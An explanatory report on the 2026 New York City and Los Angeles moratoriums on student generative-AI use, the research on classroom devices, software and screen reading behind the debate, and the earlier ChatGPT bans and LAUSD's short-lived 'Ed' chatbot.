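# Parent campaigns and learning research behind the 2026 New York and Los Angeles limits on student AI use

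## The September 2026 limits on student AI use in New York and Los Angeles

On September 2, 2026, officials of the two largest school districts in the United States announced that most of their students would not use generative artificial intelligence (AI) in school during the 2026–27 school year. New York City Public Schools suspended its use from preschool through eighth grade and allowed limited use in high schools. The Los Angeles Unified School District (LAUSD) blocked it for all students on district-issued laptops and tablets. Teachers in both cities may still use AI, and each district has a group working on what should come next.

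Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that produces new text, images or other content in response to a request. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, New York City Public Schools' written guidance for families, distinguishes it from AI in the broad sense, which includes any computer system that finds patterns or makes predictions. The district's restrictions apply only to generative AI. By that definition, they cover a program that writes a new hint for a child but not one that predicts which arithmetic problem the child should try next and selects it from a fixed bank.

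Both districts also distinguish between student and teacher use. Student-facing AI is AI that students use themselves, such as a chatbot or an AI tutor (a program set up to teach or give hints). A teacher who asks the same chatbot for a lesson plan is not using student-facing AI, even if the teacher uses the plan in class.

### New York City

Mayor Zohran Mamdani and the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI from 2-K (the city's program for two-year-olds) through eighth grade. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), it affects nearly 600,000 students, or two-thirds of the system's enrollment. The city also prohibits companion chatbots, which offer students emotional support, in every grade, including high school.

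Much of the generative AI in city schools is built into products that schools bought for other purposes, so the moratorium extends well beyond ChatGPT. Mamdani told reporters that the city would drop, or disable the AI in, more than 38 programs it had previously allowed. In the NYC Mayor's Office's transcript, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), his education adviser Ailish Brady gives as examples Amira, a reading tutor, and the products of HMH, a large publisher of reading curricula. She said the city will remove any program that cannot run with its AI switched off.

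High school students may use generative AI in two settings, career preparation and a set of five pilots. Students in career and technical courses, or working toward certain certificates, may use the AI tools their coursework requires, with a teacher supervising. Each pilot is built around a product the district has approved. Every high school student must also complete two 45-minute modules a year on how AI works, where it goes wrong and how it handles personal data. Students in the pilots and career programs take a longer course.

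The pilots are small, and Mamdani capped each at 45 minutes a week. In English classes, students use Quill for up to 15 minutes a week to practice close reading and supporting claims with evidence. Edia coaches students through math problems step by step and asks them to explain their reasoning, for up to 20 minutes a week. Brisk Teaching runs practice activities on texts or videos chosen by the teacher. The mayor's office allows 10 to 20 minutes of Brisk once or twice a week, while the school district lists 20 to 40 minutes a week in one or two sessions of 10 to 15 minutes, which would total only 10 to 30 minutes. Students use Playlab for particular assignments, in which they also examine the AI's output for bias. In Intel AI-Ready Schools, they spend one period a week for a semester designing an AI response to a community problem.

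The mayor's office also limits the pilots to 50,000 students in general education classes and to five classes per high school, and the district allows each student only one pilot. If nearly 600,000 students make up two-thirds of enrollment, the remaining third, in high school, is roughly 300,000, so about one high school student in six could take part if every place were filled. For the rest, the only permitted uses are the two modules and whatever a career course requires.

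Most of the exemptions are for students with disabilities and English learners. Federal law entitles many students with disabilities to an individualized education program (IEP) or a 504 plan, which is a lighter set of accommodations, and the moratorium exempts assistive technology provided under either plan. Brady gave the example of eye-tracking software that lets a student with severe cerebral palsy type a paper by looking at letters. English learners can still use the tools they need to follow lessons and communicate, including a translation app that the education department built.

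Almost nothing changed for teachers. Samuels said the March guidance still applied, so staff may use approved AI tools for planning and operational tasks. Chalkbeat's *NYC to ban student AI tools in 2-K through 8th grade* (2026), which drew on an internal presentation, lists lesson planning, translation and drafting messages among the permitted uses. Staff may not use AI for grading, monitoring behavior, or decisions about student placement, promotion or graduation.

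The city announced screen limits the same day, but only the one for the youngest students is binding. From 2-K through second grade, students may not use a computer or tablet individually in class. The district recommends no more than 30 minutes of individual screen use a day for grades 3 to 5 and no more than 45 minutes for grades 6 to 8. It gives no figure for high schools. When a reporter asked, Samuels said of the youngest grades that "there will be no one-to-one device use" and called the minutes for older children "our recommendation."

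The binding rule has exceptions of its own. Tests that children take on a computer do not count, nor do remote-learning days, assistive technology, or centrally approved lessons in subjects such as coding and robotics. A teacher may also use a smart board or a tablet with a whole class or a small group, since the rule concerns a child alone with a device. (The figure of 45 minutes appears in three unrelated places in the city's plans: a day of individual screen use in middle school, a week of a high school pilot, and the length of one AI literacy module. News summaries are worth reading with that in mind.)

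### Los Angeles

The Los Angeles policy is shorter and extends to higher grades. Senior administrators imposed it on their own authority, and several school board members learned of it only at a committee meeting on September 2. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that the policy bars all students from using generative AI on district devices, but teachers may still use it on theirs. Previously, students aged 13 or over could use approved AI tools after completing lessons in digital citizenship and reviewing the district's rules on responsible use. A district spokesperson described that earlier policy to K-12 Dive, a trade publication, and confirmed by email that the new restriction covers the 2026–27 school year. Blume, however, reports that staff told the board it would last "until further notice."

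The district blocks AI tools with a web filter. According to Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, a report for the Los Angeles newsroom LAist, software called Lightspeed stops district Chromebooks from opening any site or app in its category of AI tools, and tablets have a comparable program. The filter also applies when a student signs in to a district profile on a personal laptop, but not when the student uses that laptop without signing in. The district has no policy on such use.

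Published figures for how many students this affects differ by more than 100,000. Dale estimated 378,000, and LAist's *LAUSD students head back to school* gives that number as the district's projected enrollment for 2026–27, from transitional kindergarten (the year before kindergarten) through 12th grade. Other accounts put the district's enrollment at more than half a million. The nearest official figure is 497,105 for 2025–26, in the California Department of Education's *Largest & Smallest Public School Districts* (2026). For the same year, the district counted 392,654 actively enrolled students in early fall, according to LAist's *LA Unified loses students across the district as immigration sweeps intensify*.

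The state's and the district's counts for the same school year differ by about 104,000. The most likely explanation is charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, and which California's statistics commonly group with the district that authorized them. The state department does not break its total down, so this is an inference. The district's own count is a better guide to how many students the AI block covers, because the filter runs on district devices and accounts. Even that count of 378,000 is probably a little high. Dale (2026) reported in mid-September, in *LAUSD delays vote on school closure consultants, but promises hard decisions ahead*, that enrollment had fallen faster than the district projected.

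| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Grades under the moratorium | 2-K through 8th | All |
| Students affected | Nearly 600,000 | About 378,000 (projected) |
| High school | AI literacy modules, career courses, five pilots for at most 50,000 students | No generative AI on district devices |
| How it works | Schools may not use software with student-facing generative AI; the city switches off AI features or drops the product | Web filter on district devices and accounts |
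| Teachers | May use approved tools for planning, not for grading | May use AI on district devices |
| Who decided | Mayor and chancellor | Senior administrators |
| Period | 2026–27 school year | 2026–27 school year |
| Next step | Advisory coalition reports in April 2027 | Board committee makes recommendations by the end of the school year |

The mayor's office called New York's moratorium the "nation's broadest." It is the broadest by number of students, but Los Angeles went further by grade on the same day.

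### Reading the research

Arguments over both policies rely on studies of how technology affects learning, and these studies vary widely in how much they can prove. The most common weakness is treating a correlation as a cause. Two things are correlated when they tend to rise and fall together. Suppose a survey finds that students who use a chatbot for homework get lower grades. That finding alone can't show whether the chatbot lowered their grades, because students who were already struggling could be turning to it more often, or a third factor, such as a shortage of experienced teachers, could be both pushing a school toward software and lowering its grades.

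A randomized trial is the standard way to test whether a treatment causes a difference in scores. Researchers assign people by chance to a group that gets the treatment or a comparison group that does not. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, both in things like past grades and family income and in things nobody measured, such as patience. If their scores then differ at the end, the treatment is the best explanation. In schools, researchers often assign whole classes or whole schools, because students who sit together share what they have. Where researchers can't assign the treatment by chance, as with a citywide phone ban, they may compare places that changed a rule with similar places that did not. This evidence is weaker because something else may have changed in the same places at the same time.

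A well-run, month-long trial of a math tutor with tenth graders is good evidence about that tutor, those students and that month. It is weak evidence about seven-year-olds learning to read. The New York moratorium covers seven-year-olds but not tenth graders.

Trials also use different tests, so a point gap in one is hard to compare with a point gap in another. Researchers therefore use the effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.

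Take ten invented students. Five learn without an AI tutor and score 56, 68, 70, 72 and 84, an average of 70. Their distances from that average are −14, −2, 0, 2 and 14. Square each distance and add up the results to get 400, divide by one less than the number of students to get 100, and take the square root. The standard deviation is 10 points. The other five learn with the tutor and score 58, 70, 72, 74 and 86. Their average is 72 and their spread is the same. Then:

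effect size = (72 − 70) ÷ 10 = 0.2

If the scores on this test had been closer together, with a standard deviation of 4, the same two-point difference would have been an effect size of 0.5. A negative effect size means the treatment group did worse.

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move a student from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 58th. That is a modest gain for one child, but it would be noticeable if every child in a school system made it.

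The effect size alone does not show whether the gap is real. With five students in a group, one student's bad night's sleep could produce a two-point gap. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. If the true effect is 0.2, a trial needs roughly 400 students in each group to have an 80 percent chance of getting a significant result. A small trial that finds "no significant effect" may have had too few students to detect one.

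Within a week of the announcements, reporters had offered two explanations for them. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, traced both policies to parents' concern over classroom technology, while Sequeira (2026), in *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use*, placed them in the context of growing anxiety about how AI affects learning. Judging how far the parents' campaigns and the research on learning explain the two districts' decisions requires separating the effects of devices on learning, the effects of chatbots on learning, and the officials' reasons for acting.

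## Research on computers in the classroom before chatbots

The parents who campaigned against classroom technology in 2025 and 2026 drew heavily on research about laptops, tablets and math programs. Much of it is older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and concerns software that could check a student's answer but not write one. Researchers had asked whether giving students devices raises test scores, whether practice programs raise them, whether people understand less on a screen than on paper, and how device use relates to scores on international tests. The answers differ a good deal, so it matters which one a campaigner or company quotes.

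### Giving students laptops

A one-to-one program gives every student in a school a laptop or tablet. The most thorough test took place in rural Peru, as part of One Laptop per Child (OLPC). A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced OLPC in 2005, hoping to supply children in poor countries with $100 laptops. Governments ended up paying about $200 for each laptop, and Peru took 902,000, more than any other country.

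The laptop, the XO, came with about 200 e-books and 39 applications, mostly general tools, games and programming environments. Tetris was installed, but students couldn't add other video games because they had no internet access and the XO couldn't run Windows programs.

*Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2017) reported the first large randomized trial, in 318 primary schools. The program raised the number of computers per student from 0.12 to 1.18, but after 15 months it had made no difference to achievement or enrollment.

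Supporters could fairly object that 15 months was too short, since teachers need time to work out how to use a laptop in a lesson and a child who grows up with one might benefit years later. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025) tested this objection in *Laptops in the Long Run* by following a different set of Peruvian schools for about ten years. Their 2024 working paper describes how they chose the sample. Peru's original lottery covered 956 schools. The researchers left out 105 one-teacher schools, because the government gave laptops to all of them, and the 320 schools chosen for the first trial, because the government gave laptops to that trial's comparison schools after it ended. The lottery had assigned 296 of the remaining 531 schools to receive laptops and 235 to go without. Those 235 schools later got some laptops, but never more than about 0.4 per student.

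Second graders in these schools took national exams every year from 2009 to 2016. Their average scores were very slightly lower in the laptop schools, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial was large enough for the researchers to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a gain of more than 0.05 standard deviations in math or 0.03 in reading. A gain of 0.05 would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 52nd.

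The laptop schools did slightly worse on one measure: the share of students who moved up to the next grade fell by 1 percentage point. In *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026), a short brief on the published study, Cueto and colleagues also report that students were about 2 points less likely to finish primary school on time or to apply to university on time, but neither estimate is precise enough to exclude no effect at all. Anyone quoting the 2024 draft will find a gloomier summary, with "lower on-time primary and secondary completion" in its abstract. Even there, the authors warned that those results lost their significance once they allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested. (Test twenty outcomes at the 5 percent level and, on average, one will look significant by luck.)

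The researchers surveyed 140 of the schools in 2013. Teachers in the laptop schools were 35 percentage points more likely to have received training, but they were no better at using the machines, and computer use in class had risen only a little. Students used the laptops at home more. Their skill with the XO rose by 0.40 standard deviations, but hardly any of that gain carried over to ordinary computers and none to using the internet. Tests of reasoning and verbal fluency showed no gain. The trial therefore mostly tested the effect of adding laptops without changing the teaching.

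The Peru study has limited relevance to New York or Los Angeles. The Peruvian schools were poor and rural, with teachers taking several grades at once, and their students had neither YouTube nor a modern reading program. An American student with a Chromebook has more learning material and more distractions. Internet access itself may matter. Lakdawala and colleagues found that scores in Peruvian schools rose by 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations one year after the internet arrived and by 0.06 to 0.11 after five. Their evidence is weaker because they compared schools before and after connection, and the connections were not assigned by lottery.

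The best-known evidence on one-to-one programs in general is more favorable. *Learning in One-to-One Laptop Environments* (Zheng, Warschauer and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 65 journal articles and 31 doctoral dissertations published between January 2001 and May 2015. It also included a meta-analysis of 10 studies, which averaged their results and gave more weight to the more precise studies. The laptop programs raised achievement by an average of 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Zheng told Education Week (2016) that this was noticeably less than the effect of small classes or individual tutoring.

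Zheng and colleagues had only ten studies to analyze, and they complained that a disproportionate share of the research consisted of small case studies in one school or a handful. Such studies are open to bias, since a principal eager enough to win a laptop grant may also retrain the teachers and rewrite the lessons. The 0.16 effect could therefore be partly due to good principals. It could also be right for schools that plan their teaching around the laptops, which Peru's did not.

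Before the 2025 follow-up, supporters of classroom devices could say that nobody had waited long enough to see the benefits. That defense no longer works for programs that supply laptops and little else. But the follow-up also falls far short of the evidence campaigners might want that laptops damage children's learning. Test scores in the laptop schools were flat, and promotions fell by only 1 point.

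### Practice software

Programs such as Khan Academy, DreamBox, i-Ready and IXL have a narrower purpose than a laptop. They set math problems, check the answers, and in many cases explain mistakes or choose what the student should try next.

*Upgrading Education with Technology* (Escueta, Nickow and colleagues, 2020) is the main review of the trials. It covers only developed countries and includes only randomized trials and regression discontinuity studies. A regression discontinuity study compares groups just on either side of a cutoff, such as schools that narrowly qualified for a grant and schools that narrowly missed it, because the two are assumed to be otherwise nearly alike. The review separates access to technology from computer-assisted learning. Giving school-age children computers did little for their achievement, but programs that taught or drilled a particular subject did better,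 most consistently in math.

The Peru researchers make a similar distinction for developing countries, but caution that the software programs that raised scores there often ran after school, which gave children extra hours of instruction. A child who stays for an extra hour of math on a computer might have gained as much from an extra hour of math on paper.

Schools have bought a great deal of math software, but math scores have not risen. *The 5 Percent Problem*, a 2024 Education Next article by Laurence Holt, an adviser at the education nonprofit XQ Institute, suggests this is because few students use the software as recommended. Studies of the four big programs all found respectable gains "for students who used the program as recommended," which for Khan Academy meant at least 30 minutes a week. In the Khan Academy study, which covered 99 school districts, only 4.7 percent of students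 used it that much. *The solution for the 'other 95 percent' to learn math* (Horn, 2024) puts the share at roughly 5 percent for each of the four programs.

It takes only a line of arithmetic to see how a gain of that kind disappears. Take 1,000 students, of whom 47 use the program as recommended and gain 0.26 standard deviations, the figure from the Khan Academy study. Suppose the other 953 gain nothing. Then:

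average gain = (47 × 0.26 + 953 × 0) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.012

On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 47 regular users would be 2.6 points ahead, and the average for all 1,000 students would rise by about an eighth of a point. Researchers would need about 105,000 students in each group to detect an average gain that small, compared with about 400 for an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

| Program | Year of study | Gain among students who used it as recommended | Average gain if 5 percent did so and the rest gained nothing |
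|---|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy | 2022 | 0.26 | 0.012 (at 4.7 percent) |
| i-Ready | 2019 | 0.22 | 0.011 |
| DreamBox | 2016 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| IXL | 2023 | 0.14 | 0.007 |

The last column is an illustration that assumes the other 953 students gained nothing, though students who use a program a little may learn a little. If they gained a tenth as much as the regular users, the average would rise to about 0.04, which would still be hard to detect in a district's results.

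The gains among regular users may also overstate the program's effect, because these students chose to practice or had teachers who made sure they did. Holt cites Hilary Yamtich, a fourth-grade teacher in Oakland who ran her own study and pointed out that keener students are more likely to turn to Khan Academy in the first place. If the 47 would have pulled 0.16 ahead of their classmates with any worksheet, the program would have added only 0.10, and the average gain over all 1,000 students would fall to 0.005. A randomized trial avoids this problem by comparing everyone who was offered the program, including the students who never logged in, with everyone who was not. Districts should also care about this comparison because they pay for every student who is offered the program.

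Few students practice enough, and not all of the reasons are their fault. The DreamBox researchers traced most of the variation in practice to teachers and schools rather than to student preferences. Stacy Marple, a researcher at the education organization WestEd, watched a seventh grader who had been told to isolate a variable "using the principles of equivalency and inverse operations." The student clicked each answer in turn and told Marple she didn't really know what the question meant. In another classroom, the program counted its video explanations as hints and deducted points for watching them, so few students did.

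Holt's figures can support opposite policies. A company could argue that its program works and that schools should make sure students use it properly. Ken Koedinger, who studies education technology at Carnegie Mellon University, points to solid evidence that students learn more when they practice more. But parents could argue that a product 95 percent of students don't use properly is a poor use of money and class time. Federal purchasing rules don't help decide which policy is better. To buy a program with Title I funds, which go to schools with many low-income students, a district needs evidence from at least 300 students. At Khan Academy's rate, a company could find 300 regular users in a group of about 6,400.

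Research on software has had no update comparable to the Peru follow-up. Korbey (2025), in a feature on digital math practice for the same magazine, reports that most students get too little practice, partly because teachers have more than two dozen standards to cover each year. This is a reason to want a good practice program, but it doesn't show that schools have one. Scientific American's *The backlash against screens in schools is escalating* (2026) sums up the research as showing that tools which merely drill new skills don't promote learning, while interactive ones with immediate feedback do. The distinction is plausible, but the article gives no effect sizes, and many math programs do both. The overall picture is therefore roughly the same as in Holt's 2024 account: some programs probably help the students who use them properly, but average results in ordinary schools are much smaller.

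### Reading on screens and on paper

Studies of reading take much less time than studies of laptops. An experimenter can give one group a text on paper and another group the same text on a screen, then ask both the same questions. *Don't throw away your printed books* (Delgado, Vargas and colleagues, 2018) combined 54 studies comparing paper with screens, published from 2000 to 2017, with 171,055 participants. Readers scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on paper, both in studies that compared two groups and in studies where the same people read in both ways.

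Four very large studies supplied 165,778 of those participants, nearly all of them. Leaving these studies out barely changed the average. But results varied widely between studies, and reading conditions explain some of the variation.

| Condition | Number of comparisons | Advantage for paper (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Grades 1 to 6 | 8 | 0.19 |
| Grades 7 to 12 | 8 | 0.15 |
| Undergraduates | 36 | 0.28 |
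| Readers set their own pace | 20 | 0.09 |
| Time limit | 27 | 0.26 |
| Informational texts | 34 | 0.27 |
| Stories only | 7 | None (−0.01) |

The differences between age groups are not statistically significant, so the review gives no reason to think that children suffer more from screens than undergraduates do. Time pressure and type of text do have statistically significant effects. Without a time limit, the advantage for paper is too small to distinguish from zero.

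If readers were getting used to screens, paper's advantage should have shrunk between 2000 and 2017, but Delgado and colleagues also found that it grew. One explanation is the shallowing hypothesis, the idea that people skim so much on screens that they carry the habit over to texts that need more care. More experience with screens would then make the problem worse. The trend is consistent with this hypothesis, although screens, texts and experiments also changed over those years.

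In *Decoding digital reading*, Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2026) combined 56 studies in a network meta-analysis, which can rank several options even when no single study compared them all. For example, if one study compares tablets with paper and another compares computers with paper, the method can use both results to compare tablets with computers. Paper's advantage depended mostly on scrolling. When readers had to scroll, paper was ahead of the various devices by 0.35 to 0.48 standard deviations. When they did not, the gap was 0.03 to 0.12, and none of those differences was reliable.

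A 0.21 advantage for paper might lead a school to take away tablets, but the 2026 result might lead it to choose e-books that turn pages instead of scrolling. Delgado and colleagues had seen a hint of the same pattern. Paper's advantage was 0.25 when the digital text scrolled and 0.13 when it did not, but the second group had only 12 comparisons, so they could not distinguish this difference from chance.

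Tüchler and Cain (2026), in *Effects of Medium, Text Structure and Participant Characteristics on Reading Comprehension*, randomly assigned 120 German students aged 9 to 12 to read two factual texts either on two sheets of paper or on a computer, where they had to scroll. The children had as much time as they wanted and answered six questions on each text without looking back. Those who read on the computer understood less, even after the researchers allowed for vocabulary and skill at recognizing words. The children's ratings of how hard the task was matched their scores in the computer group but not in the paper group. This doesn't fit well with overconfidence, which psychologists often blame for poor comprehension on screens.

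Tüchler and Cain point out that there is little research on readers aged 9 to 12. Only 13 of Delgado's 54 studies included them, and the results of those 13 contradict one another. The systematic review *Children's reading outcomes in digital and print mediums* covers a wider range of ages and outcomes, and reports that most studies of children found no difference between print and digital. That count may be misleading, because small studies often miss real effects. *An investigation of the effects of different text formats*, with children aged 11 and 12, also found no significant difference between a printed textbook and its digital version.

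Paper probably has a small advantage for children reading factual texts that would need scrolling on a screen. All of this evidence comes from short experiments, in which participants mostly read a plain text in a single sitting. Delgado and colleagues excluded texts with hyperlinks so that the paper and screen versions would be comparable. Tüchler and Cain suggest that a small loss on each text could add up over years of schooling. This is possible, but none of these studies followed a class for a year to test it.

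### What the PISA surveys can show

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA). PISA tests 15-year-olds around the world in math, reading and science, and asks them about their schools and habits. Both sides of the argument over classroom technology cite it because its samples are so large.

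In the OECD's first big report on computers in schools, its director for education, Andreas Schleicher, wrote that countries that had invested heavily in them had seen no appreciable improvement in reading, mathematics or science, according to EdSurge's *OECD Report Finds ‘No Appreciable Improvements’ in Technology’s Impact on Learning* (2015). He added that technology had done little to close the gap between rich and poor students.

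Tes' *There’s much more to Pisa than Scotland’s headline scores* reports that in the 2022 PISA results, covering 81 countries and economies, students who spent up to an hour a day on devices for learning at school scored 14 points higher in math than those who spent none. The 14-point difference is adjusted for the social and economic background of students and schools. ProFuturo's *Students and Screens* reports that students who spent one to five hours a day learning on devices also did better than those who spent none. Students who used devices for fun at school for up to an hour a day scored 49 points higher than those who did so for five to seven hours.

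Critics of classroom devices quote the findings on distraction. Teacher magazine's *Insights from PISA* reports that students who said they became distracted in every or most math lessons scored 15 points lower than those who said this never or almost never happened. The OECD treats 20 points as roughly a year of learning at that age, so the gap is about three-quarters of a year. The OECD's *Managing screen time* reports that nearly one in three students gets distracted by using devices in class. The OECD reports elsewhere that 59 percent of students said classmates' phones, tablets or laptops diverted their attention in at least some math lessons, though only 18 percent said so in Japan.

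None of these gaps shows that devices raised or lowered anyone's score. PISA tests each student only once, so it can't compare the same student before and after a school hands out laptops. Falling behind could also cause distraction. A student who has lost track of a lesson on quadratic equations may start looking at something else on the laptop, and would have scored badly with or without it.

A third factor can produce a gap out of nothing. Imagine 100 students in well-run schools, who all score 490, and 100 in badly run schools, who all score 460. Devices have no effect on anybody. But well-run schools find it easier to keep laptops working and plan lessons around them, so 80 of their students use one for up to an hour a day, against 30 in the badly run schools. The rest use none. Then:

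average for users = (80 × 490 + 30 × 460) ÷ 110 ≈ 482

average for non-users = (20 × 490 + 70 × 460) ÷ 90 ≈ 467

In this example, laptop users are 15 points ahead, slightly more than the 14 points in the real survey, even though the laptops had no effect. Adjusting for family income would remove the gap only if income tracked how well a school was run. The OECD's adjustment is useful, but it can only account for what the survey measured.

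The same problem affects the 49-point gap between light and heavy leisure use, which is more than two years of learning by the OECD's measure. A teenager who can spend five to seven hours of a school day on entertainment is probably missing most of the teaching, and taking away the device seems unlikely to recover two years of learning by itself. Comparisons between countries involve even more third factors, since countries that buy many computers differ from the others in wealth, curriculum and much else.

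PISA is good for measuring how common something is, so its figures on distraction are useful. PISA 2025 is another survey at one point in time, so it can't establish cause either.

### Devices, software and distraction

In 2026 people cited this research for different claims. T. Philip Nichols, who studies education at Baylor University, argues that widespread computer use has not raised test scores, and a Vermont bill to let parents opt their children out of screen time cited his work, according to *Several states — and the LA public schools — are setting limits*, an NPR report by Carrillo (2026). The Peru trials support his claim, which is about devices. Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist, told the US Senate in early 2026 that educational technology had stymied children's cognitive development. He used some of the same findings to argue that the technology does harm, but a lack of gains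 is not enough to show harm.

The absence of gains may be reason enough for a school to spend its money on something other than laptops, but taking away laptops it already owns requires another argument, such as what students would do with the time instead.

Defenders of classroom technology usually talk about software. Tracy Weeks of Instructure, the company behind the classroom platform Canvas, told Carrillo that "not all minutes are equal." Weeks has a commercial interest in this claim, but research on math programs supports her view that half an hour of practice with feedback is different from half an hour of videos. Her point is also a fair objection to any screen-time limit that applies regardless of what is on the screen. None of the trials tested a cap like the 30 or 45 minutes a day that New York recommends, and the one-hour mark in PISA comes from a survey of 15-year-olds who were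 not randomly assigned to different amounts of device use.

Distraction is a separate issue because it depends on what else a device can do and on what the student at the next desk is watching. Research on the Peruvian laptops could hardly test for it because they had no internet, and the reading experiments used plain texts. The evidence that distraction accompanies lower scores comes mostly from surveys, while studies of phone bans test a remedy that leaves school laptops in place. Teachers seem to recognize the difference between learning from a device and being distracted by it. In a 2026 EdWeek Research Center survey described by Scientific American, they said educational technology had a positive effect on engagement and mastery of skills but a negative effect on behavior in class.

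Some objections to classroom technology do not depend on test scores. *The Longstanding Research Supporting the New Ed Tech “Backlash”*, a June 2026 newsletter from the National Education Policy Center (NEPC) at the University of Colorado Boulder, lists concerns that digital products narrow the curriculum, collect children's data and reach schools without proper oversight. A district could reasonably limit software on those grounds even if every program raised math scores. However, the newsletter gives no effect sizes and did not measure learning.

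There is also the least research on the youngest children, the only students in New York with a binding screen limit. The Peruvian exams tested second graders, the oldest students that limit covers. The reading studies with children mostly involved older ones, and PISA does not test students younger than 15.

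## 2022 to 2024: chatbot bans reversed and phones removed

New York and Los Angeles had restricted generative AI once before September 2026. Both districts blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release in November 2022, and both had reversed their bans by August 2023. Los Angeles then paid for its own chatbot, which it switched off less than three months after launch. Over the same years, schools across the country began taking away students' phones, and campaigners against classroom AI later pointed to the phone bans as proof that parents could change school policy.

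### The first ChatGPT bans

In December 2022, the Los Angeles school district blocked ChatGPT on all its networks and devices to "protect academic honesty" while it assessed the risks and benefits, according to a spokesperson quoted in Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*. New York's education department confirmed in January 2023 that it had also blocked ChatGPT. Jenna Lyle, a spokeswoman, told Government Technology that the department had imposed the block in December, after schools asked for it.

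New York had reasons besides cheating for blocking ChatGPT. In Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*, Lyle cited "negative impacts on student learning" and doubts about the safety and accuracy of the content. She said ChatGPT could answer questions quickly but "does not build critical-thinking and problem-solving skills." This was a prediction in January 2023, since the chatbot had been public for little more than a month and nobody had had time to measure its effect on a class.

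The block applied to teachers as well as students, but only on the department's devices and networks, so students could still use ChatGPT at home. Schools could request access to study the technology. Adam Stevens, a history teacher at Brooklyn Tech, told Chalkbeat that the block was counterproductive and that people had feared Google in the same way 15 or 20 years earlier. He suggested that a class could work out how to improve a chatbot's answer to an essay prompt.

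The department began to reconsider almost at once. By February, the schools chancellor, David Banks, was looking for the right "guardrails" for using ChatGPT, according to City & State New York's *After banning ChatGPT, NYC Schools consider how to use it* (2023). In May he reversed the policy, writing in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* that "knee-jerk fear and risk overlooked the potential of generative AI" and that students would work in a world where they needed to understand it. He pointed out that the city had only put ChatGPT in the same restricted category as YouTube, Netflix and Roblox.

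Banks based his change of mind on talks with technology companies and on what teachers were already doing, not on any measurement of learning. His main example was a Queens middle school where students checked the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers and teachers were trying out AI to plan lessons and grade papers.

In October 2023 the district announced an AI Policy Lab, which it planned to run with the nonprofit InnovateEDU as the hub of a network of about 15 school districts. Klein (2023) reported in *180 Degree Turn* that the lab's agenda included privacy, how to talk to parents about AI, and whether students should use tools like ChatGPT for assignments at all. Keith Krueger, head of an association of school technology officials, told Klein that AI was already "in almost every product that you already purchase." New York's 2026 moratorium had to cover many such products.

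Los Angeles reversed its chatbot block more quietly. In August 2023 its superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said the district was considering a more permissive policy, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). The district later allowed supervised use from age 13, a policy it dropped in September 2026.

### "Ed," the Los Angeles chatbot

That August, in a back-to-school speech at Walt Disney Concert Hall, Carvalho announced that an AI chatbot named "Ed" would become the district's newest student adviser. He put the initial investment at $4 million and hoped donors would cover half, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Ed’ an AI chatbot will be LAUSD’s newest student advisor* (2023). The district chose AllHere, a Boston company that had built chatbots to improve school attendance, and agreed to pay it up to $6 million over five years.

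The district launched Ed on March 20, 2024, with balloons, a DJ and a person dressed as the sun. Ed combined a website, which brought grades, assignments and test results together under a single login, with a chatbot that answered questions about them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD’s new student advisor is an AI bot that designs academic plans* (2024), about 1,000 students had tested it since January, and the launch made it available at 100 struggling schools with about 54,000 students. Children under 13 could not use the chatbot. Nor could students at independent charter schools, which have their own technology and enroll about 110,000 students. (That figure supports the charter-school explanation for the gap of 104,000 between the state's and the district's enrollment counts.)

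Ed was far more limited than ChatGPT because it used only the district's own information and answered only questions it recognized. At the launch, a 12th grader asked for her grades and got them. She then asked which school meetings her parents could attend, and the chatbot listed two kinds without the promised links. Carvalho said Ed was 93 percent accurate, compared with 86 percent for ChatGPT, but high accuracy is easier for a chatbot that can decline most questions.

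Some parents had doubts about Ed from the start. In a Facebook group called Parents Supporting Teachers, Sharyn Obsatz asked what Ed would collect about her child, who would see it, and how the district would keep hackers out. Carvalho replied that student data would stay inside the district's system and that the participating companies would not have access to it.

On June 14, 2024, AllHere furloughed most of its staff, and the district, which had paid the company $3 million, switched the chatbot off the same day. Officials said they had seen no earlier sign of trouble, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students* (2024). The website stayed up, and families could still find the same information through its menus. Carvalho later said he would appoint a task force to find out what had gone wrong, and the district ruled out any further payments to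 AllHere, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported.

Chris Whiteley, a former senior director of software engineering at AllHere who had been laid off in April, contradicted Carvalho's assurance about data. He said that the chatbot unnecessarily shared students' personal information with outside companies and that overseas servers processed seven of every eight requests. He also said he had warned the district and received no reply. A district official said that such conduct would break AllHere's contract. The district's inspector general then opened an inquiry and interviewed Whiteley (Keierleber, 2024, *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data*). Whiteley's claims are allegations, but they are specific, and he was in a position to know how the software worked.

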